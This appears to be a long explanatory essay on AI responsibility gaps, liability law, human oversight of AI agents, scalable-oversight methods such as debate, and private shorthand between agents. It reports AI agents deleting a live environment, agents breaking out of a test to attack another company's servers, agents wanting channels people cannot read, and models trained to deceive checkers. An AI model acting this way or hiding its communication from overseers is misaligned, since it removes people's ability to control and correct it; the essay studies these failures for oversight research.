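Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are worth having. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers decisions in which important values conflict and every option wrongs someone or leaves something important undone. Deciding which of two patients gets the only available ventilator might be an example. People who make such choices can carry the burden for years, and handing the choice to a machine could spare them. That benefit disappears if we insist on holding a human responsible for each outcome.

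This is a reasonable argument for a narrow class of decisions. It also seems to require that someone chose the machine's criteria openly, because the family of the patient who died will want to know why, and "the system decided" is a poor answer. The argument doesn't help the bank, because whether to pay customers what it owed them was not a tragic choice.

### Many hands and the nearest human

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She discussed the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Its code contained mistakes, but the manufacturer had also left out hardware safeguards that earlier models had, tested the machine poorly and given its operators cryptic error messages. No single person's mistake accounted for the deaths and injuries. Nissenbaum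 also criticised the treatment of bugs as inevitable, and software companies for claiming ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

When many people contribute to a harm, several of them can each be a little at fault, even though each may be able to point to somebody else. A supervisor can also be at fault for the way she divided the work.

When a system fails, an operator who had little control over it sometimes gets far too much of the blame. Madeleine Elish (2019) calls this person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs blame and so protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft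 while trying to make sense of what was happening. Much of the commentary focused on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

The operator may also have done something wrong. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. They brought no criminal charges against Uber, although the company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking and had given one person the tedious job of monitoring a car that seldom needed intervention.

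The engineer in the payments case could easily be treated this way. Her name is on the approval, and both the bank and the company that supplied the model would benefit from saying that she should have looked harder. Amazon gave a somewhat similar explanation for the Kiro outage, which it attributed to an engineer's broad permissions. Supervisors who approve work they cannot assess are exposed to this kind of blame almost by design.

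### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Some other reports give higher totals. US officials have confirmed to several news organisations that American forces were involved. Those forces used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled intelligence and targeting platform built by the software company Palantir, to plan the day's attacks. They struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

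According to most press accounts, the information about the school was out of date. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) draws on a Bloomberg report that cited sources familiar with the Pentagon's investigation. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images taken years before the attack showed dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some intelligence analysts noticed the changes, but nobody updated the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a similar Los Angeles Times account, in which investigators found that an analyst's note had gone unnoticed and that military systems did not share information. Air Force Times reported that the school also had its own website.

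The role of AI is less clear. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, denies that AI picks targets. In October he described targeting as a process in which AI speeds up planning (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Another Palantir executive told the BBC that accountability remained with the military organisations using the system (Dataconomy).

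Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven at the time. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that it apparently played no decisive part in selecting them. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A supplier might therefore be unable to explain its model's role even if it wanted to, because its customer holds the records.

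Matthias's argument does not fit this case well, because the harm was foreseeable. Armies know that buildings change use and that old databases contain mistakes, and some analysts had seen the evidence that could have prevented the harm. The unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people for the strike, though the article also says that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. If so, blaming the last person to approve the strike would make that person a moral crumple zone. The analysts, the people who maintained the database, the builders of the software and the commanders who set the pace all contributed to the harm.

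The pace may deserve most of the scrutiny. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and that one person can now do it in four hours. If those 50 people worked 40-hour weeks, they spent about four hours of work on each strike, compared with about 14 seconds now. Other people may check targets before or after this stage, so the figures do not show how long anyone spent on the school. But people decide to work at that speed, and the risks are easy to foresee. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the unreleased Pentagon review also lists cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm among the causes. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, that would be a gap in active responsibility.

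There is also a gap in public accountability, even though somebody could probably explain what happened. An investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The investigators seem to have been able to reconstruct a good deal. That month, 46 Democratic senators asked the Pentagon for an explanation, and more than 120 Democratic members of the House asked whether Maven had been used to identify the school as a target. Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

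### Liability without following the task

Matthias deliberately treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. Legislators tend to separate them, which lets a victim recover money from a company that may have done nothing blameworthy. Employers, for example, have long been liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers were careful.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, is the most developed version of this approach for AI. It applies to products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for the damage that a defective product causes, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected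 behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This rule holds manufacturers liable despite the unpredictability that Matthias thought would excuse them.

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Many claims about AI would fail if the law did not make this easier. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

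A further presumption applies when a claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence, in particular because of technical complexity. The claimant then has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The preamble's examples of such difficulty include having to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

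Suppose that an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient an overdose, and her experts cannot interpret the thousands of pages of logs that the manufacturer hands over. She can still show that she used the pump correctly, that her readings were normal beforehand and that other patients had similar overdoses. If this evidence convinces the court that a defect is likely, the court must presume one, even if neither she nor the judge understands what the pump's software did. The manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption, and will find that harder if it cannot explain its own product.

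The directive leaves manufacturers a defence that resembles Matthias's argument. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant, and member states may exclude the defence in certain circumstances. Courts will have to decide whether a flaw that nobody could find in a trained model counts as undiscoverable if ordinary testing would have revealed the resulting bad behaviour.

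The underpaid customers in the payments case could not use the directive, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data but excludes purely financial losses. They would have to rely on their contracts with the bank, which is probably simpler.

For other claims, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have applied where national law requires a claimant to prove fault, for instance when an AI system unlawfully rejects a job applicant. The claimant would still have had to prove the defendant's fault, but under certain conditions a court would have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it later did so. Such claims now depend on the differing laws of the member states.

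California has taken a narrower approach. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the simplest version of the responsibility gap, in which a company blames the AI. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and can present evidence about causation and other people's share of the fault.

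Liability can still be hard to establish when an agent does something nobody asked for. Suppose an agent deletes a hospital's live records system, much as Kiro deleted Amazon's environment, and a patient in California is harmed as a result. AB 316 would prevent the hospital and its supplier from blaming the agent, but to win a negligence claim the patient would have to show that one of them had failed to take reasonable care. They could reply that no agent had behaved that way before, though this argument gets weaker with each incident that becomes public.

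Lawmakers could go further and treat agents like employees, so that whoever deploys an agent is liable for what it does wrong in the course of its work. Courts sometimes excuse an employer when an employee was pursuing his own purposes. Excusing the deployer of a rogue agent on this ground would make less sense, because a victim can at least sue an employee, whereas an agent has no money. Such a rule could make a small business pay for a flaw in a model that only the supplier could have fixed, but letting the business recover the money from its supplier would solve much of this problem.

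None of this helps the families in Minab. US law allows some claims against the federal government for its employees' negligence, but not claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime. The government could choose to pay the families without admitting fault or explaining anything.

### What compensation leaves unanswered

Even where liability law works well, it may not explain what went wrong. A court that presumes a defect can award damages without anyone identifying the defect, and the same product may remain in use. The insulin patient would have her money, but other patients would not know whether their pumps were safe. The next Air Canada customer could not learn from the ruling against the airline whether its chatbot would give wrong guidance again.

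Liability gives companies a reason to find out what their products did. A manufacturer needs that evidence to rebut a presumption of defect, so it has an incentive to keep usable records and perhaps to pay for research into the model's internal workings. The strength of this incentive depends on the sums involved. No airline would investigate a language model over an award as small as the one in the Air Canada case. A company may also prefer to settle serious claims confidentially, and regulators and other victims may then never learn what it found.

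In the payments case, the bank can repay its customers within days of comparing the old and new programs. The regulator still needs to know whether the agents made similar mistakes elsewhere in the software, which depends partly on why they made this one. Investigators can find this out only if the agents left evidence that someone can understand. Some customers may also want the bank to acknowledge that it took a risk with their money without telling them. The bank could do that immediately, without reading any of the agents' messages, because it chose to use the agents.

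## Human oversight and its limits

Most organisations would rather prevent a failure than explain it afterwards, and the usual safeguard is a person who watches the AI system and can stop it. In the payments case, the bank's engineer had this role. She could have refused to approve the new software, and she presumably wanted it to pay customers correctly, but she approved it. Whether another engineer would have done better depends on what effective oversight requires.

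### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a person can do this only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, meaning the ability to avert the harm, which a broken stop button doesn't give her. She needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognise the risk and choose an action that would reduce it. She needs self-control, which she may lack if she is exhausted or the job is too dull to hold her attention. Finally, her intentions have to fit the role. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software might meet the other three conditions and use the position to do harm.

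An overseer who cannot follow the task usually lacks epistemic access. The engineer had the power to reject the software, but nothing she saw gave her a reason to do so. Her self-control would also have been strained, because few people can stay attentive through thousands of messages they don't understand. Her intentions would have been strained too if her manager wanted the software finished quickly, because she would have had a reason not to check too carefully.

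People can sometimes know enough to oversee a task without being able to follow it. A factory worker who sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague knows enough to press the stop button, even if she knows nothing about the robot's software. A comparison with the old program would have been enough for the engineer.

Sterz and colleagues point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also what most philosophers require for moral responsibility. So an overseer who lacks epistemic access through no fault of her own is not to blame for what she misses, though she may still be blamed for it, becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

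### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the companies that put these systems on the market (providers) must design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Providers must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and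 border control.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets separate duties for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, and keep its logs for at least six months. Constantino argues that the two articles make sense only together, because a provider's controls are useless if the deployer assigns nobody able to use them.

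Most of Article 14 fits the four conditions. The override and the stop button give overseers causal power, and the requirements about understanding and interpretation give them epistemic access. But the article applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves courts to decide how much an overseer must understand. It also does not require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors.

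These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Many of the technical standards that companies need in order to comply are unfinished. Even after those dates, the bank would probably not have to comply, because settling payments does not appear to be among the Act's high-risk uses.

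### How often people catch errors

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms each, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy also fell among very experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%.

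A product on sale should be wrong far less often than that, so the figures don't transfer directly to hospitals. But doctors have more reason to trust a system that is seldom wrong, so they may be even less likely to notice its mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify independently. The system's explanations do not reliably help, and they sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

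In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people overseeing a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants, who all knew Python, used the agent to do six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote code with a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants could find it only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or writing their own tests. The researchers had warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

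Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers did better than beginners (57% against 17%), but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they found the defect, but they may have spent some of that time fixing it.

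Each task involved a single function, so most participants could probably have followed the work if they had looked more closely. In some other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks, and this seems to have made people more careful for a while. They caught 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. These numbers are small, but they are some evidence that overseers may become less careful quite quickly when an agent usually works well.

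Better displays may not make people more accurate at checking an AI agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who checked the step-by-step record of an agent operating a computer missed small but important errors. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

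### Approval without review

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is conceptual or based on artificial tasks. Software companies have data on real use, because many coding agents ask the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate does not prove that users approve without reading. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

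To find out whether people read permission requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's AI classifier for reviewing commands blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

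Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a disaster would have had no consequences for them, and developers protecting their own company's data might be more careful. Even so, human review would have to improve greatly to match the classifier. The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the classifier missed. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous ones, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

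Data from real sessions show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users choose between the two modes, so the difference may partly reflect who they are and what they work on.

Many users stop giving approvals. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*. About 20% of the time, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without asking for approval, and by 750 sessions this rose to more than 40%. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem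 to watch for trouble instead of approving every step, which is probably a better use of their attention. This still depends on trouble being visible, and Dissanayake's participants missed defects that weren't visible.

### What overseeing does to the overseer

Someone who only confirms a machine's choices may also feel less responsible for them. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, they saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system let some participants choose any of the six but limited others to four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

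Participants with only one available action felt much less responsible than the others, and felt that they had known less and had less influence on the outcome. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Restricting the options improved decisions only when a single one was left, so the only arrangement that made the drone safer also made its overseers feel least responsible. The participants were not trained drone operators and no real drone was at risk, so professionals might feel differently. A person who approves whatever an agent proposes is in much the same position as the one-option group, even if she is able to reject its proposals.

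Feeling responsible may not be enough to make someone act. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a study of self-driving cars in which people generally accepted responsibility for the vehicle. Their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong.

Over time, overseers may lose the skills they need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies to AI agents what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, the operator gets less practice but still has to step in when the machine fails, which is usually when the job is hardest. Some evidence of this comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI to find growths during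 colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell from 28% before AI was introduced to 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry about a feedback loop in which careless approvals could teach models that careless work is acceptable, because developers train models partly on people's responses. They propose pausing at important decisions, rotating overseers before they tire, and having people regularly practice without AI. A bank could adopt all of these measures, but each would reduce the speed it bought the agents for.

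### Green's objection

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can therefore do harm. A government that wants to use a flawed algorithm can point to an official who is supposed to correct its mistakes. The public gets a false sense of security, and if something goes wrong, attention turns to the official instead of the decision to use the algorithm. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review the plan before the agency was allowed to go ahead.

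Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, but they think it is too early to give up on oversight. They cite a 2020 study in which Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues examined a US child welfare hotline whose staff used an algorithm's risk scores to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They could do this because they also had the callers' allegations and other records. The engineer in the payments case, by contrast, had only test results produced by the agents she was supposed to oversee.

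Another reply to Green is that a law can require oversight to be effective, as Article 14 does, so that rubber-stamping breaks the law. This works only if regulators find out which overseers are rubber-stamping. They could do so fairly cheaply by planting known errors and counting how many the overseers catch, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A deployer whose staff caught 14% of planted errors would find it hard to call its oversight effective. Green's demand for evidence is therefore compatible with the four conditions, and Article 14 would be a better rule if it required such evidence.

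### Using AI to help people judge AI

AI may be able to help people oversee agents that they cannot oversee unaided. Scalable oversight is researchers' term for methods that let people judge work beyond their own ability. People have trouble judging such work during training as well as in use, because developers often reward models for answers that human raters prefer. Raters who cannot tell a good answer from a merely convincing one will reward the convincing one.

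In the simplest method, critique, one model produces an answer and the same model or another lists specific faults in it. A person then checks each criticism and decides whether to accept the answer. This helps because confirming a fault is usually much easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) found that people who read a model's critiques of a summary noticed about 50% more faults. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) reported that models trained as critics found more errors in code than people paid to review it. The critics also invented errors, though less often when a person worked with them.

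A critic's failure to report a fault is weak evidence that the work is sound. The critic may have missed the fault or been unable to put it into words. Saunders and colleagues found signs of the second problem in their models, which seemed to detect flaws that their critiques did not mention.

*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a training method in which two models defend opposite answers to a question and take turns replying to each other. A judge who knows less than either model picks the winner, and training rewards that model, so each side gains by exposing the other's omissions and false claims. The proposal relies on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

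In the payments case, one model might argue that the new software pays everyone correctly, and the second that it underpays customers who joined in the middle of a month. The first model produces a calculation to show that it doesn't. The second disputes one line of the calculation, where the code leaves out a day's interest. The dispute is now about one line of code and one clause in a contract, and the engineer can read both without having to read the rest.

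Irving and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for optimism. A judge with limited time who listens to one adviser can reliably settle only questions whose answers have short proofs, the class called NP. If she listens to two perfect debaters instead, she can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. This works because the judge has to follow only one path through all the arguments the debaters could have had.

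Real debaters are not perfect, and the experimental results are less clear. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on questions about stories they could not read, while the debaters had the full text and could quote from it. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, against 60% without one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) covered a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. Debate did better than having one model argue for an answer that might be wrong. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, however, debate helped mainly where the debaters had a text that the judge had not seen, and results on tasks such as mathematics were mixed. This matters for agents because the bank's engineer had access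 to all the code but lacked the time or skill to assess it.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people who already had opinions about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Participants were about 10% more accurate after an AI debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, although those with mainstream beliefs gained more than sceptics did.

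A third approach is to train the model to write answers that are easy to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, sometimes had to write correct solutions and sometimes wrong ones that looked right. A much smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell them apart, and the prover was rewarded for convincing it. After several rounds, people working under time pressure became better at confirming the correct solutions but worse at spotting the deliberately wrong ones, which is a serious drawback if the model ever has a reason to deceive. A model trained only to get the right answer was more accurate, but its solutions were harder to follow, so a developer may have to give up some accuracy to get work that people can check. The method also needed problems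 with known answers, which rules out most policy advice.

### Arguments too long to fault

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a weakness of debate in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). Suppose a dishonest debater presents a 1,000-step argument for a false conclusion, and one step is wrong. Each step looks plausible, and neither debater knows which one is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge the flaw. If the judge checks ten steps at random, she has a 1% chance of finding the error. She cannot reject every long argument either, because many true conclusions also need long arguments.

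This problem is close to that of work no one can follow, except that the AI checker cannot follow it either. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial answer in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their protocol, the honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation even if the dishonest one can do vastly more, and the judge has to check only a few steps. But the protocol requires someone to set out the reasoning as a definite sequence of steps that the honest debater can carry out, and a lot of expert judgement does not take that form.

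*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a form of debate in which the honest side does not have to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. One model breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how probable each one is. The first model then picks an estimate to argue against, and the two repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can check. An honest estimator that cannot locate a flaw can lower its estimates slightly across many claims. If the dishonest opponent cannot locate the flaw either, it will struggle to show that any one estimate is wrong.

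The proof assumes that the conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in these probabilities. Arguments in which a single bad step invalidates the conclusion can violate this assumption, and long software projects contain many such arguments. The objection therefore still applies to some long arguments, but no longer to all of them.

### Judging research proposals

These methods usually need an AI system that can tell good work from bad. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task with no answer key. A model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77%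 of the time, while the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60%.

Guessing would give 50% on average, but on 92 pairs a guesser's score would quite often be five points higher or lower. A score of 60% is therefore only weak evidence that the model can judge proposals at all. Two other models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to chance, though both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

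A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that the models also had little time to think. Both might do better with more effort. The human figure is also somewhat inflated, because the test leaves out the pairs on which the researchers were unsure or nearly tied. Before they discussed their disagreements, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so a regulator who asked one expert about an ordinary pair would not get a very dependable answer.

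### Who answers when AI checks AI

A company could still have a second model check the first and a third check the second, leaving a person to supervise only the third. Joshua Engels and colleagues studied chains like this, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They rated the models in four games on a chess-like scale, then estimated how often a chain could control a system rated 400 points above its first overseer. In chess, the stronger player would score about 91% with that lead. The estimate was 52% for debate but only 9% to 14% for the other games, which included finding hidden weaknesses in code.

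Adding checkers helps most if they make different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults independently, only 1% get past both, but if they tend to miss the same faults, as many as 10% could. Using several copies of one model is therefore a poor way to add checkers, and even models from different companies may miss the same faults if they learned from similar data.

Whether the engineer can answer for the result depends on what the critics report to her. If a critic reports that a particular line of code breaks a particular clause in the contract, she can read both, decide whether the critic is right and defend her decision to the regulator. If the critics report only that they found nothing, she can tell the regulator which critics she used and how many planted faults they had caught. The regulator could compare that account with what other banks do, but it covers only the checking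 and doesn't explain why the agents wrote what they did.

The bank would still have to decide how many missed faults it could accept, and a person can answer for that decision without understanding any of the code. A person also has to decide when relying on the checkers is not enough. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although its own testers approved most of the dangerous commands. The advice makes sense for an expert who has few commands to read and can tell what each one does. It is much less useful to someone in the engineer's position, who would first have to learn the agents' abbreviations.

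## Private shorthand between AI agents

Before the engineer in the payments case can learn the agents' abbreviations, she has to find out what kind of unreadable text they are. Journalists have used "secret language" for several things, and a patient reader can recover nearly all the meaning from some of them and almost none from others.

### Four kinds of unreadable message

A message may be hard to read because the writer left out words that the reader needed. During one coding session, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 wrote, "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original". Programmers call a failing test red, so the model presumably meant that each new test failed on the old code, as it should if it detects a fault there. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) found signs of such writing in all nine leading models they studied.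 The models used more rare word combinations than human writers do, and more often described objects with verbs that suit living things, such as a software function that "swallows" something. The researchers did not test readers on the text, but earlier research links these features to difficult reading.

A convention is a meaning that members of a group share because they are used to it. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company's servers. It reports that agents began messages with "zz" because their reading tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order. The letters mean nothing in English, but anyone who knew how the tool sorted messages could work out that they put a message at the top of the list.

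A writer uses a cipher to hide a message's meaning from anyone who lacks the key. In the Second World War, German operators typed German into Enigma machines, which replaced each letter with another according to settings that changed daily. An enemy who knew German still needed the day's settings to read the messages. Fortune (2026) reported that some agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared to discuss wanting channels that people could not read, but this does not show that they had a cipher.

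Neuralese consists of numbers instead of words. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a developer can connect two models so that one passes such a list directly to the other. A message might begin 0.41, −1.73, 0.08 and continue for thousands of numbers, none of which stands for a word. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) traces the term to a 2017 paper on neural networks that learned to send each other such lists. A single model can also reason in numbers without writing out its reasoning. In both cases, a glossary would not help, and researchers would have to study what the numbers do inside the model that receives them.

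The bank's agents wrote in abbreviations, so their messages probably mixed compression and convention. The engineer needs patience and some knowledge of the field to read the compressed parts. For the conventions, she also needs the earlier messages in which the agents settled on them.

### How agents come to share a code

Agents can develop a private shorthand without intending to. Suppose two of the bank's agents keep running into customers who joined in the middle of a month. One agent describes these customers in full in its first message. The other calls them "mid-month accounts" in its reply, and a few messages later they are "mids". Both agents understand the word, so neither has any reason to return to the longer phrase. One of them then writes "mids" in the team's shared notes. Other agents pick up the word from the notes, and an agent that joins a week later may never see the full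 description.

A private shorthand can develop only if agents have something to tell one another. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five identical agents hidden mathematical functions to predict and let each agent test only a few inputs. They told the agents that a message board existed but did not tell them to use it. Some models never posted, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run. The models that did communicate posted more when the agents were working on the same functions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.63 out of 1 without the board and 0.94 with it, so a company that forbade its agents to communicate might get much worse results.

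Shorthand also requires some pressure to be brief. Developers pay for every token a model generates, and a model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once. Clark and colleagues trained a small model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences, rewarding it for correct sentences and penalising it for long ones. In runs where nothing tied the model to its original style, it left out the optional word "that" more than 98% of the time, whereas people include or omit the word depending on the context. The model also dropped "that" from constructions it had not practised. No reader took part in the training, so the model was not penalised for being hard to read. The experiment concerned grammar rather than new vocabulary, but it shows how a model can become terse without being instructed to.

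Finally, the agents need to remember what worked. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Signals to Structure*, using a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. One agent sees four objects, such as a small red circle and a large blue square, and has to tell another agent which one to pick. It can send only a short string of letters that mean nothing at first. Both agents then learn whether the guess was right. They play 200 rounds with a pool of eight objects. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

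With 27 possible messages, agents that could see only their last 20 rounds were right about 66% of the time by the end. Agents that also read a public table of the messages that had worked so far reached 83%. Private notebooks made no difference in that version of the game, but agents with notebooks reached 87% when there were 25 possible messages. Each average comes from only a few runs, and the results varied a good deal.

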